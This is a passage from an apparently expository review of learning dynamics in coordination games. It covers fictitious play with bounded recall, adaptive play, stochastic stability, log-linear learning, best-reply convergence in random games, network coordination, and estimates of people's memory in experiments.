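Foster and Young trace the endless disputes and chases in their games to two defects of fictitious play. The players randomise too little to escape an unproductive pattern, and they give too much weight to the distant past. In the long run, players who forget old rounds and occasionally make mistakes match in nearly every round. Mistakes also affect which match they end up on, since some equilibria are easier to leave by accident than others.

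### Short memory alone is not enough

Suppose each player best-replies to the frequencies of the last $k$ rounds only. With $k=1$, this is simultaneous best reply. In *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, Sela and Herreiner prove that for every $k$, however large, there are many two-by-two games in which such players may never match. Let a match on A pay $x$ to player 1 and $z$ to player 2, let a match on B pay them $y$ and $w$, and let a mismatch pay 0. The proof covers games in which

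- $x/y$ and $w/z$ are both above $k-1$, or
- $x/y$ and $w/z$ both lie between $s$ and $s+1$, for some whole number $s$ from 1 to $k-2$.

For example, let $k=3$, and suppose player 1 gets 5 when both play A and 1 when both play B, and player 2 gets the reverse. Player 1 switches to B only after player 2 plays B three times in a row, and player 2 switches to A only after player 1 plays A three times in a row. If each starts with their preferred action, they play (A,B) three times and (B,A) once, and repeat this cycle forever.

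When $k$ is 2 or more, each condition requires both ratios to exceed 1, so the players must prefer different matches. Players with identical payoffs have $x=z$ and $y=w$, so $w/z$ is the reciprocal of $x/y$ and the two ratios cannot both exceed 1.

Players with identical payoffs can fail to coordinate forever if they remember only a few rounds. Suppose both players get 1.5 for a match on A, 1 for a match on B and 0 for a mismatch, and each remembers three rounds. A player chooses A if the other's remembered frequency of A is above 0.4, which means at least two rounds out of three. After three mismatches in a row, one player has seen the other choose A at least twice and the other has seen it at most once, so they mismatch again. For example, if player 1's last three actions were A, A, B and player 2's were B, B, A, they continue with (B,A), (A,B), (A,B), (B,A), and this four-round cycle repeats.

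More generally, if the better match pays $r$ times as much as the other and $k$ is odd, players who have only ever mismatched continue to do so whenever

$$r<\frac{k+1}{k-1}.$$

The limit is 2 for $k=3$ and 1.2 for $k=11$. If $k$ is even and $r$ is above 1, players who haven't already matched eventually remember equally many rounds of each action. Both then choose the better action and keep choosing it. So when one match is worth 10% more than the other, players will coordinate if they remember ten rounds but may not if they remember eleven.

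Sela and Herreiner also give a proof that a player with full recall and a player with bounded recall eventually match, with probability one, in every two-by-two game of this kind, but it overlooks some opening beliefs. Suppose matching on either action pays 1, and a player with full recall starts out believing that the partner will play A with probability 0.7. If the partner copies that player's last action, the two can keep switching actions forever without matching.

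### Adaptive play

Young's 1993 model, adaptive play, adds randomness by giving players incomplete information about the past. Bokrantz (2010), in *Nash equilibrium selection by convention*, describes the procedure. In each round:

1. Each player independently draws $k$ of the last $m$ rounds at random, without drawing any round twice.
2. Each player takes the others' frequencies in this sample as a forecast.
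3. Each player chooses a best reply to the forecast.
4. The new round enters the memory and the oldest one drops out.

If $k=m$, every player sees the whole memory, and the rule is fictitious play with bounded recall. If $k$ is smaller, mismatched players may draw different samples, so one may switch while the other stays. For example, if $k=1$, $m=2$, and the last two rounds were (A,B) and (B,A), each player is equally likely to see A or B and copies it, so they match with probability 1/2. Inertia breaks the cycle of mismatches in much the same way.

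A convention is a state in which the players have chosen the same strict equilibrium in all of the last $m$ rounds. Every possible sample then contains only that equilibrium, so everybody repeats it and play never leaves the state. Such a state is called absorbing. No other state is absorbing, because a memory can stay the same from round to round only if all its rounds are identical, and the players are certain to repeat a combination of actions only if each action is the unique best reply to the others.

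Foster and Young state that if each player in a two-player coordination game draws $k$ of the last $m$ rounds, and $k/m$ is at most 1/2, the players reach a convention with probability one. The reason is easiest to see when a mismatch gives both players 0. From any history, there is some chance that both players draw the latest $k$ rounds and keep drawing those same rounds for the next $k$ rounds, so that they play one combination $k$ times in a row. If that combination is a match, they can then keep drawing the $k$ matching rounds and repeat the match until it fills the memory.

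If the combination is a mismatch, say (A,B), player 1 can draw the $k$ rounds just played, in which player 2 always chose B, and switch to B. Player 2 can stay on B by drawing the older rounds to which B was a best reply, which are all in memory because $m$ is at least $2k$. One of these older rounds drops out after each new round, but player 2 can replace it with a round in which player 1 chose B, so B remains a best reply. After $k$ rounds of (B,B), both players can keep drawing those rounds and choosing B until every round in memory is (B,B).

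From any history, the players have at least some fixed positive probability of reaching a convention within $m+k$ rounds. As with inertia, they are therefore certain to reach one eventually. Which one they reach depends on the early rounds and on chance.

### Counting mistakes

Now let each player, with a small probability $\varepsilon$ in each round, choose an action at random instead of best-replying. No state is absorbing any more, because enough mistakes can dislodge any convention. Let $\mu^{\varepsilon}(h)$ be the share of time that play spends in state $h$ in the long run. The state is stochastically stable if

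$$\lim_{\varepsilon\to0}\mu^{\varepsilon}(h)>0.$$

In the game that pays 2 for a match on A and 1 for a match on B, with $k=10$ and $m=20$, a player chooses A if the sample shows A more than a third of the time. A player therefore has to see at least four A's to leave the convention on B, and four mistakes by the other player are enough. If player 1 chooses A by mistake four times, player 2 may draw all four of those rounds in four samples in a row and reply with A each time. Player 1 may then draw player 2's four A's and reply with A too. From there, the players can reach the convention on A without any more mistakes.

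To leave the convention on A, a player has to see at least seven B's. The chance of leaving B is therefore of order $\varepsilon^4$ and the chance of leaving A is of order $\varepsilon^7$, so the time players spend on A is of order $\varepsilon^{-3}$ times the time they spend on B. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is a factor of about a million, ignoring the constant. Because the ratio grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, only the convention on A is stochastically stable.

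This result depends on how the players draw their samples. Bokrantz describes a variant by Sjaak Hurkens in which players may draw the same round more than once. A player could then draw a single mistaken round ten times, so one mistake is enough to leave either convention, and both are stochastically stable.

When a game has more than two equilibria, the easiest path from one to another may pass through a third. Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, accounts for this with trees. A tree for equilibrium $i$ has one arrow out of every other equilibrium, and following the arrows always leads to $i$. Each arrow has a resistance, which is the share of mistaken observations needed to make somebody switch. The equilibrium whose tree has the lowest total resistance is stochastically stable. Young's example has three conventions about property in marriage: the woman owns everything,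 the man does, or they own it jointly. Sole ownership gives the owner a payoff of 5 and the other 1, and joint ownership gives both 3. The lowest total resistance is $1/6+1/4=5/12$ for joint ownership and $1/6+3/8=13/24$ for either kind of sole ownership, so joint ownership is stochastically stable.

If two players each get payoff $x_i$ from match $i$ and nothing from a mismatch, the arrow from $i$ to $j$ has resistance $x_i/(x_i+x_j)$. For every match except the best, the arrow with the lowest resistance leads directly to the best match, and its resistance is below 1/2. Every arrow leaving the best match has resistance above 1/2. The tree with the lowest total resistance is therefore rooted at the best match, however many matches there are.

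### The better equilibrium is also the safer one

In two-by-two games, the number of mistakes depends on what players lose by deviating. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, use the standard definition of risk dominance: an equilibrium is risk-dominant if the product of the two players' losses from deviating alone is larger there than at the other equilibrium. Suppose both players receive these payoffs, and both matches are strict equilibria:

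| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | $a$ | $b$ |
| **B** | $c$ | $d$ |

Player 1 chooses the row and would lose $a-c$ by leaving (A,A) and $d-b$ by leaving (B,B). Player 2 would lose $a-b$ and $d-c$. If $a>d$, then $a-c>d-c$ and $a-b>d-b$, and all four losses are positive. Therefore

$$(a-c)(a-b)>(d-c)(d-b),$$

so the better match is risk-dominant.

The product is related to mistakes in the following way. Player 1 leaves A when the share of B in the sample reaches

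$$f_1=\frac{a-c}{(a-c)+(d-b)},$$

and player 2 leaves when it reaches a similar share $f_2=(a-b)/((a-b)+(d-c))$. It takes only one player to start the move, so leaving A requires the smaller of $f_1$ and $f_2$. Leaving B requires the smaller of $1-f_1$ and $1-f_2$. Leaving A is therefore harder if $f_1+f_2>1$, and this rearranges to the inequality above. With large enough samples, only the better match is stochastically stable.

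When payoffs are not identical, the stochastically stable equilibrium can be worse for every player. Bokrantz gives the example of a stag hunt in which two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag and 2 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts hare, that hunter gets 3 and the other gets 0. A hunter who switches alone therefore loses only 1 by leaving stag, compared with 2 by leaving hare. With samples of ten, four mistakes can end the stag hunt, while it takes seven to end the hare hunt. Hare is therefore stochastically stable, although both hunters would prefer stag.

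Players' attitudes to risk can reverse this. Mohammadi and colleagues study agents who value an uncertain payoff $R$ at $\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E[e^{\beta R}]$, which gives more weight to good outcomes when $\beta$ is positive. In a large population playing this stag hunt with uniform mistakes, stag becomes stochastically stable once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.28. With identical payoffs and $b=c$, the better match is stable for every $\beta$. Optimism has a similar effect in adaptive play. Khan (2021) shows that when players in a two-player game best-reply to the most favourable belief their sample allows, the convention they like best is always among the stochastically stable ones.

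### A game in which mistakes select the worse outcome

With more players, rare mistakes can lead to the worse equilibrium even if all payoffs are identical. Let four players each choose A or B, and let everyone receive:

| Number of players on A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to each player | 1.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 |

The best outcome is for all four players to choose B. Suppose they are doing so, and each bases its choice on a sample of ten rounds from a memory of at least twenty. Ten mistaken choices of A by one player can then move everyone to A. The other three may all draw those ten rounds, in which case each expects 0.01 from switching to A and 0 from staying on B. All three therefore switch together, and the first player follows.

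When all four players are on A and one chooses B by mistake, the others each expect 0.02 from staying on A and 0.01 from joining B, so they stay. They would switch only if their samples included rounds in which all three others chose B. Each such round takes three mistakes, and the switch takes at least eleven in total. As mistakes become rarer, the players therefore spend nearly all their time on A and get 1 instead of 1.9.

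This game has the same gains from switching as an example in Maruta and Okada's *Multiplicity and Sensitivity of Stochastically Stable Equilibria in Coordination Games* (2007). They show that tiny payoffs in the middle of the table can determine which equilibrium is stable unless one is much better than the other. If every mixed combination pays 0, both equilibria are stochastically stable as long as the better one pays at most twice as much as the worse one.

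When players choose between A and B, each player's payoff may be the sum of the payoffs from games with each neighbour. In that case, if A is risk-dominant in the game between each pair, everybody choosing A is stochastically stable on any network, though other states may be stable too. Marcin Pęski proved this, according to Newton (2018) in *Building Stable Conventions*. Newton shows that the result still holds when the players follow different rules, provided each rule makes switches to A at least as likely as the mirror-image switches to B.

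In the four-player game, a player is equally likely to err whether the error lowers the payoff by 1.9 or 0.01. Under some other rules, players err less often when an error would lower their payoff more, or when their payoff is already high. In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026), players test their beliefs about one another and explore less when their payoffs are higher. In the simplest case, the stable outcomes are the approximate equilibria that give the worst-off player the highest payoff. When all players receive the same payoff, these are the approximate equilibria with the highest shared payoff.

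### Log-linear learning

Under log-linear learning, which Lawrence Blume introduced in 1993, costly mistakes are exponentially less likely than cheap ones. In each round, one randomly chosen player revises while the others repeat their last actions. The reviser chooses action $a_i$ with probability

$$\frac{\exp\bigl(u_i(a_i,a_{-i})/T\bigr)}{\sum_{a_i'}\exp\bigl(u_i(a_i',a_{-i})/T\bigr)}.$$

The temperature $T$ measures how much the player randomises. As $T$ approaches 0, the rule approaches one-at-a-time best reply. Smooth fictitious play uses the same formula, but players respond to average past play instead of the latest actions.

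As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out, log-linear learning and adaptive play both define a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one. For log-linear learning, the long-run probabilities have a simple formula. If all players receive the same payoff $u$, the probability of combination $a$ is

$$\mu(a)=\frac{e^{u(a)/T}}{\sum_{a'}e^{u(a')/T}}.$$

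In other potential games, the potential takes the place of $u$. Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an $\epsilon$-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, verify the formula by showing that play moves from $a$ to $a'$ as often as from $a'$ to $a$. Suppose the two combinations differ only in player $i$'s action. Player $i$ revises with probability $1/n$ in either case, and the sum $S$ in the denominator of the choice rule is the same, because the others' actions are the same. So

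$$\mu(a)P(a\to a')=\frac{e^{u(a)/T}\,e^{u(a')/T}}{n\,S\,\sum_{b}e^{u(b)/T}},$$

and exchanging $a$ and $a'$ changes nothing.

In the game with payoffs 2, 1, 0 and 0, the weights at $T=0.2$ are $e^{10}\approx22{,}026$ for (A,A), $e^5\approx148$ for (B,B), and 1 for each mismatch. The players therefore spend 99.3% of their time on (A,A), 0.7% on (B,B) and less than 0.01% mismatched. In the four-player game, they spend about 99.99% of their time on the best outcome at $T=0.1$, although uniform mistakes would lead them to the worse one.

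The formula holds only if players revise one at a time. If both players revise in every round of the two-player game at $T=0.2$, their actions become independent of each other in the long run. They play (A,A) 98.7% of the time and are mismatched 1.3% of the time. Mismatches are more than a hundred times as common as when players take turns, and they last longer because both players tend to switch at once.

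In the stag hunt, log-linear learning selects the equilibrium where both players hunt hare, because it has the highest potential. Log-linear learning selects the best outcome only if that outcome also has the highest potential, which is always the case when all players receive the same payoff.

### Selecting well takes longer

In the long run, players who randomise less spend more of their time at the best outcome, but they take longer to reach it. The following table gives exact results for the game with payoffs 2, 1, 0 and 0.

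| $T$ | Long-run share of (A,A) | Average number of revisions to get from (B,B) to (A,A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.0% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 85.3% | 18 |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 300 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 44,000 |
| 0.05 | Over 99.9999% | 970 million |

To leave (B,B), a player has to accept a payoff of 0 instead of 1, which happens with probability $1/(1+e^{1/T})$ at each revision. Half of the time, the other player revises next and usually switches to A too. Otherwise the first player revises again and usually goes back to B. The wait is therefore about $2e^{1/T}$ revisions when $T$ is small. Lowering $T$ from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the share of the best outcome by less than one percentage point but makes the wait about 150 times longer.

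In *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games*, Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2012) study the mixing time, which is the number of rounds until the probabilities are close to their long-run values from any starting point. They prove that in the worst potential games, the mixing time grows exponentially with $1/T$ and with the largest difference in potential.

For games with many players, Maddux and colleagues give the first bound that covers all potential games. The players need a low enough temperature $T$ to get within a given distance of the highest potential, and the number of rounds in the bound grows like $e^{4/T}$. Overall, the bound grows exponentially with the number of players. They point out that some such growth is unavoidable without further assumptions, because finding a near-maximum of a general potential is NP-complete. The bound is also very loose.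 For two players with four actions each, payoffs between 0 and 1, and a single best outcome that is 0.5 better than the next, it gives about $10^{26}$ rounds to get within 0.1 of the best payoff, although the game has only 16 combinations of actions.

The long-run probabilities may therefore be a poor guide to what players do in any realistic period. Sandholm (2007), in *Evolution and Learning in Games*, warns that large populations, or players who rarely err, can stay for a very long time in a state that is not stochastically stable. *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games* (2011) describes the same pattern under log-linear learning, where play can settle into one temporary distribution of actions for a long time and then jump to another.

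The length of the wait depends on who interacts with whom. Suppose everyone in a large population is on B, and two players who match each get 2 on A or 1 on B, while a mismatch gives them nothing. If everyone plays against everyone else, about a third of the population has to choose A by mistake before anyone else wants to switch. If people play only against their two neighbours on a ring, one mistake is enough. Each neighbour of the person on A then expects 2 from A and 1 from B, so A can spread around the ring. Auletta and colleagues prove that log-linear learning approaches its long-run probabilities much faster on a ring than when everyone plays against everyone else.

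Small samples can speed up the change in the same way. *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* (2026) describes a result by Gabriel Kreindler and Peyton Young about people who each look at a random sample of $k$ others, with $k$ at least 3, and choose with some randomness. A match on the new action gives a payoff of $1+\alpha$, and a match on the old one gives 1. They call selection fast if the average number of revisions per person before half the population adopts the new action stays below a fixed limit, however large the population. They prove that selection is fast whenever $\alpha>k-2$. One adopter in the sample is then enough to make the new action the best reply, because $1+\alpha$ exceeds the total payoff of $k-1$ from matching the others on the old action. With samples of three, this condition requires a match on the new action to give more than twice the payoff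 of a match on the old one. A smaller advantage can also be enough if people randomise sufficiently, but then more of them choose the worse action by mistake even after the change.

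## Simulations and theorems about randomly drawn games

Researchers designed the spiral and the doctrines game to make fictitious play slow or unstable. To find out what usually happens, others draw the payoffs at random. In the simplest version, they fill an $n\times n$ table with independent draws from a continuous distribution, and each entry is the payoff to both players. The players follow a rule from a random starting point, and researchers either simulate many such games or prove what happens as $n$ grows.

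The payoff distribution doesn't affect best-reply dynamics, because a player only needs to know which payoff is highest. Collevecchio, Mimun and colleagues (2024), in *Basins of attraction in two-player random ordinal potential games*, therefore treat a random game as a random ordering of its $n^2$ outcomes. Players using fictitious play average payoffs, so the sizes of the payoffs matter too, and results from one distribution may not hold for another.

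Random draws show typical behaviour, but they reveal little about games with structure. In a coordination game with $n$ actions each, every action has a match, so there are $n$ pure equilibria. A random table of shared payoffs has that many with probability

$$\frac{n!\,(n-1)!}{(2n-1)!},$$

which is 1/3 for $n=2$ but only 1 in 92,378 for $n=10$. A simulation of large random games will therefore almost never include a choice between ten meeting places.

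### Taking turns in a random game

An outcome is an equilibrium if its payoff is the highest of the $2n-1$ payoffs in its row and column. A random game with shared payoffs therefore has $n^2/(2n-1)$ equilibria on average, or about $n/2$.

Two players with $n$ actions each who take turns reach a pure Nash equilibrium in very few moves. After player 1's first reply, the current payoff is the best of the $n$ in its column. Player 2 then compares it with about $n$ new payoffs in the current row. The best of these $2n$ or so payoffs is equally likely to be old or new, so player 2 moves with probability about 1/2. If player 2 moves, the new payoff is the best of about $2n$, and player 1 finds a better one among $n$ new payoffs with probability about 1/3. Continuing this way, the players make at least $k$ moves with probability about $1/k!$, so the average is about $e-1\approx1.7$ moves, however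 many actions there are.

The longest run of best replies in the whole game is also short. Karelas proves that its length is close to $\log n/\log\log n$ when $n$ is large. If each player has 1,000 actions, a run can start from any of 2,000 actions, and the expected number of runs with eight or more moves is about $2000/8!\approx0.05$. In the worst case, the players would need 1,999 moves.

Best-reply dynamics reach an equilibrium that is better than most outcomes but, on average, only slightly better than a randomly chosen equilibrium. Collevecchio, Mimun and colleagues rank the equilibria from best to worst and show that the average rank reached approaches $(e-\tfrac52)n\approx0.22n$, compared with $0.25n$ for choosing one of the $n/2$ equilibria at random. On average, about 2.7 of the second mover's $n$ possible starting actions lead to each equilibrium near the top of the ranking, and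 about 1 leads to each equilibrium near the bottom.

Even a low-ranked equilibrium is a good outcome in a random game, because its payoff must be the highest in its row and column. Collevecchio and colleagues prove that the worst equilibrium is very unlikely to rank much below $n\log n$ among all $n^2$ outcomes. With 100 actions each, that is about 460th out of 10,000. Their formulas imply that the players have an even chance of ending at one of the best 26 or so outcomes. If payoffs are standard normal, the 26th best is worth about 2.8 and the best about 3.9. In a designed game, the players could get stuck at an equilibrium worth an arbitrarily small fraction of the best payoff.

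The first mover immediately replaces their own starting action, so of the two starting actions, only the second mover's affects which equilibrium the players reach. From the same starting point, the players usually reach different equilibria depending on who moves first. Because the payoff is shared, moving first gives a player no advantage over the other.

### Two players who revise at once

When both players revise at once, they follow both of these paths together. Player 1 replies to player 2's starting action, player 2 replies to that reply in the next round, and so on. This is the chain of replies they would have made if player 1 had gone first. The replies that begin from player 1's starting action form a second chain, the one they would have made if player 2 had gone first. In every round, one player's action belongs to the first chain and the other's to the second.

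Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues use these chains to prove that play cannot end in a cycle longer than two rounds. Along each chain, every new reply raises the payoff until the chain reaches an equilibrium, and then the chain repeats that equilibrium's two actions. If both chains reach the same equilibrium, the players stay there. If they reach different equilibria, the players alternate forever between two combinations, each pairing an action from one equilibrium with an action from the other.

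With many actions, the chains almost never meet. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that for any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, if the game has enough actions, the players reach a two-cycle within

$$\frac{\log\varepsilon}{\log(3/4)}$$

steps with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.05$, this is about 10 steps.

The proof first considers a simpler process, in which players can choose only new actions or the one they used two rounds earlier. At each step, there is a chance of at least 1/2 that one of the chains settles, and then a chance of at least 1/2 that the other settles at the next step. The chance that the process lasts $T$ steps is therefore at most $(3/4)^T$. Players in the real process could also return to older actions, but the chance that they do so within a fixed number of steps goes to zero as the number of actions grows. The bound is loose, because each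 chain has more than four moves with probability only about 1/120, so the players repeat a combination within five steps about 98% of the time.

This quick convergence leaves the players with low payoffs. With 50 actions and standard normal payoffs, the equilibria that the chains reach have an average payoff above 2.5. But the players combine actions from different equilibria, so they get about 0 on average, the same as choosing at random. A little inertia would break the cycle.

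Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues also simulated games in which payoffs are only partly shared. For each combination of actions, they drew the players' payoffs from a normal distribution with correlation $\lambda$, which they varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. They drew 10,000 two-player games with 50 actions each and 1,000 with 500 actions each. At least 90% of games ended in a two-cycle once $\lambda$ reached 0.9 with 50 actions, or 0.75 with 500. As the players' interests became more alike, simultaneous best reply became more likely to end in this kind of miscoordination and reached it in fewer steps.

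### Three or four players

The result reverses with a third player. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues simulated 1,000 three-player games with 50 actions each, 1,000 with 100 actions, and 1,000 four-player games with 50 actions. When payoffs were highly correlated, simultaneous best reply nearly always reached a pure equilibrium. In the three-player games with 50 actions, it consistently did so in under 100 steps when the correlation was 0.9 or more.

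The two-chain argument doesn't apply to games with three or more players, because each reply depends on the actions of at least two others. This explains why the two-player proof fails, but not why play converges. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues have no proof for these games, and they base their conjecture about five or more players on the cases with fewer players.

The simulations also compared simultaneous best reply with softmax policy gradient, a common method in reinforcement learning. In this method, each player keeps a probability for every action and gradually shifts probability towards actions with higher expected payoffs. In three-player games with 50 actions and payoff correlations of at least 0.85, best reply converged in about a thousandth of the time. It also needed far fewer steps than the gradient method, which often took several thousand. The gradient method ended at equilibria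 with slightly higher payoffs, but the players earned much less before reaching them.

With 100 actions, best reply was between 1,000 and 10,000 times faster than the gradient method. At the lower end of the correlation range, it also found slightly better equilibria on average. The gradient method's speed depends on its step size, so a different step size could change these ratios.

### Who moves next, and how much the players share

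If players with shared payoffs revise one at a time, the order of moves affects which equilibrium they reach and how soon, but not whether they reach one. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, cite a result by Stéphane Durand and Bruno Gaujal that players in potential games reach equilibrium fastest on average when they move in a fixed rotation.

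A fixed rotation can be the worst order of play when each player's payoffs are independent of the others'. Heinrich and colleagues prove that with three or more players, the share of games in which a fixed rotation leads to a pure equilibrium goes to zero as the game grows. If a randomly chosen player moves each time, the players reach a pure equilibrium in almost all large games that have one. Players who enter a cycle under a fixed rotation repeat it forever, but a random order gives them repeated chances to leave, as with the three routers described earlier.

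With two players, the order in which they move doesn't affect whether they converge, because a player who has just played a best reply has no reason to move again until the other does. If payoffs are independent and each player has $n$ actions, the players reach a pure equilibrium with probability about $\sqrt{\pi/n}$. This is 25% for $n=50$ and 8% for $n=500$, compared with 100% when payoffs are shared.

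A small amount of sharing restores convergence in very large games. Karelas describes a theorem by Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini about two-player games in which the players' payoffs from each combination of actions are equal with probability $p$ and independent otherwise. For any fixed $p$ above zero, the probability that one-at-a-time best reply reaches a pure equilibrium approaches one as the number of actions grows.

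A rough calculation shows why. With probability $p$, a player's best reply leads to a combination that gives both players the same payoff. That combination is also very good for the other player, who stays with probability about 1/2. Each reply therefore ends the search with probability about $p/2$, however large the game is, while the chance of returning to an earlier action shrinks as $n$ grows. With $p=0.1$, the players need about 20 replies. Cycles in independent games typically take on the order of $\sqrt n$ replies to form, so $n$ has to be well above 400 for a cycle to be unlikely in that time.

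Ties can help in a similar way when there are many players. Collevecchio, Nguyen and Zhong (2024), in *Finding pure Nash equilibria in large random games*, study $N$ players with two actions each and independent payoffs, where two payoffs are equal with probability $\alpha$. The number of pure equilibria is close to $(1+\alpha)^N$, which is about $4\times10^{17}$ for 100 players who each win or lose with equal probability. There may also be traps, which are sets of action combinations that best-replying players can enter but not leave. The paper proves that as $N$ grows, players who move in random order reach an equilibrium before any trap with probability approaching one.

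The "potentialness" score mentioned earlier measures shared incentives in another way. Bichler and colleagues split the players' gains from single switches into a part $D_p$ that a potential can explain and a remainder $D_h$, and define the score as

$$\frac{\lVert D_p\rVert}{\lVert D_p\rVert+\lVert D_h\rVert}.$$

In simulations of a million games of each size with independent payoffs, larger games had lower scores on average, so a large game with unrelated payoffs is unlikely to resemble a potential game by chance. Games with higher scores were more likely to have a pure equilibrium.

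Bichler and colleagues also scored auctions, whose payoffs are far from random. An all-pay auction, in which losers also pay their bids, scored very low, and online mirror descent did not converge in it. First-price and second-price auctions scored much higher, and the algorithm converged in both.

### Coordination on a network

*Coordination problems on networks revisited* (Dall'Asta, 2021) simulates best reply and fictitious play in a coordination game on random networks that typically have 10,000 players. Each player chooses 0 or 1. Choosing 1 gives a player one point for each neighbour who also chooses 1, and choosing 0 gives $\theta$ points per neighbour, whatever the neighbours do. A player therefore prefers 1 when more than a share $\theta$ of the neighbours choose it. The players' payoffs differ, but the game has a potential, and everyone does best if all choose 1.

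Suppose everyone has four neighbours and $\theta=0.35$, so a player needs at least two neighbours on 1. If a random 20% of players start on 1 and everyone best-replies at once, only 18% choose 1 in the next round. If 30% start on 1, the share rises to 35%. Dall'Asta finds such a threshold in the starting share for both learning rules. When too few players start on 1, players get stuck in one of very many equilibria with little coordination. Above the threshold, the share on 1 quickly rises to 100%.

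For fictitious play, the threshold also depends on how much weight players give to their initial beliefs. Dall'Asta tried weights equivalent to 0.0001, 1 and 10,000 observed rounds. When initial beliefs carry a lot of weight, players learn very slowly and get stuck more easily in inefficient equilibria.

The network's structure affects both rules. Adding connections makes it harder for a small group to convert everyone else if players need a fixed share of their neighbours playing 1, but easier if they need a fixed number. For best reply, Dall'Asta finds that efficient coordination spreads more easily when a player's neighbours are often connected to one another.

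### Memory in a changing environment

So far, the payoffs have stayed fixed while the players learned. In *Learning to coordinate in a complex and non-stationary world*, Marsili, Mulet and colleagues change them during play. A state is drawn at random each round, and each agent has two strategies, which prescribe an action of $+1$ or $-1$ for every possible state. An agent who takes action $a$ gets $-aA$, where $A$ is the sum of everyone's actions, so agents in the minority get a positive payoff. The group does best when $A$ is close to 0.

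The game has the potential $-A^2/2$, although the agents don't share a payoff. If an agent plays $a$ and the others' actions sum to $B$, the agent gets $-1-aB$, and $A^2=1+2aB+B^2$. Any switch by the agent therefore changes its payoff and $-A^2/2$ by the same amount.

The agents score each strategy by what it would have earned in past rounds, with older rounds counting less. In the simulations of a changing world, they always use the strategy with the higher score, which is a form of fictitious play with fading memory. These simulations had about 316 agents and 32 states, and a new state replaced an old one every 1,000 rounds.

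Agents with some forgetting coordinated better than agents who remembered everything equally, because old rounds partly reflected conditions that had since changed, but too much forgetting made coordination worse. Agents with a recall weight of $g\approx0.92$ kept adapting, apart from occasional lapses. With $g\approx0.89$, they coordinated at first but eventually lost the ability, and the average of $A^2$ rose to roughly a hundred times its previous level. These values depend on the number of states, since with 32 states, an agent who forgets within about ten rounds has no recent experience of most of them.

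### Direct comparisons are rare

Very little research compares best-reply dynamics with fictitious play in typical games with shared payoffs. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues name fictitious play among the rules that still need a systematic comparison with simultaneous best reply. The more recent *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026) lists four recent papers on large two-player random games with correlated or tied payoffs, and describes all four as studies of best-response dynamics. Karelas, surveying related work in October 2026, mentions only one set of simulations that includes fictitious play.

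In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017) drew 1,000 two-player games with 20 actions per player. They ran six learning rules from 100 starting points in each game to test whether best-reply cycles predict when the rules fail to converge. They estimate that best reply itself fails to converge with frequency $C/(C+n_1)$, where $C$ is the number of actions per player in cycles and $n_1$ is the number of pure equilibria. For a game with one equilibrium and one cycle in which each player uses two actions, this is 2/3.

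The estimate explained more than 75% of the variation in failure rates for every rule, including fictitious play. Fictitious play failed less often than predicted because it can also converge to mixed equilibria. However, these games did not have shared payoffs. With shared payoffs, one-at-a-time best reply has no cycles, so the estimate is 0 for every game and cannot show which rule is faster or finds better outcomes.

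With two players and two actions each, one can compare the rules by hand. If the four shared payoffs and the starting combination are drawn at random, the game has only one pure equilibrium two-thirds of the time, and all the rules lead to it. Otherwise it has two, and in half of those cases the players start at a combination that is not an equilibrium. One-at-a-time best reply then reaches either equilibrium with equal probability if a coin flip decides who moves first, while simultaneous best reply never reaches one.

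Fictitious players who start mismatched always end up on the better equilibrium. As long as they keep mismatching, their two frequencies of the better action add up to 1. Because the better equilibrium is risk-dominant, there is a range of such frequencies in which both players prefer the better action, and none in which both prefer the worse one. Outside this range, each mismatch moves the frequencies towards it, and since the steps keep shrinking, the players eventually land inside. The results are:

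| Rule | Best outcome | Worse equilibrium | Endless mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time best reply | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Simultaneous best reply | 75.0% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| Fictitious play | 91.7% | 8.3% | 0% |

These percentages hold for any continuous distribution of payoffs, but only for games of this size. In large two-player games, simultaneous best reply almost always ends in a two-cycle, while players' beliefs under fictitious play still approach an equilibrium. It is not yet known how many rounds this usually takes or how good the equilibrium usually is, but a fairly simple simulation could help answer both questions.

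## Experiments with people

In repeated games, people on average behave somewhere between best reply and fictitious play. They respond to earlier rounds as well as the last one, but give older rounds less weight, and individuals differ a lot. Almost all the evidence comes from games in which the players' interests at least partly align but their payoffs differ.

### Estimating how much a person remembers

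Suppose somebody is playing the game with matches worth 2 and 1, and the partner has chosen A, A, A and then B. A best-replier now chooses B and a fictitious player chooses A. With recall weight $g$, the three A's count $g+g^2+g^3$ and the B counts 1, so the person prefers A if $2(g+g^2+g^3)>1$, or $g$ above about 0.34. After A, A, B, B, the person prefers A if $g$ is above about 0.71. Somebody who chooses A in the first case and B in the second therefore has a recall weight between about 0.34 and 0.71.

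People also make mistakes, so researchers usually assume that a person is more likely, but not certain, to choose the better action. They often use the logit rule, the formula from smooth fictitious play, with beliefs that depend on $g$. Here $\lambda$ multiplies the expected payoffs instead of dividing them, so a higher $\lambda$ means fewer mistakes. Researchers look for the $g$ and $\lambda$ that maximize the product of the probabilities of all the person's choices. A model with more parameters can always fit the same choices at least as well as its special cases, so a fairer test is to fit each model to some of the data and use it to predict the rest.

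Many choices give no information about recall, because if the partner has always chosen A, every value of $g$ predicts A. Pairs who coordinate quickly therefore provide very little data for comparing the rules.

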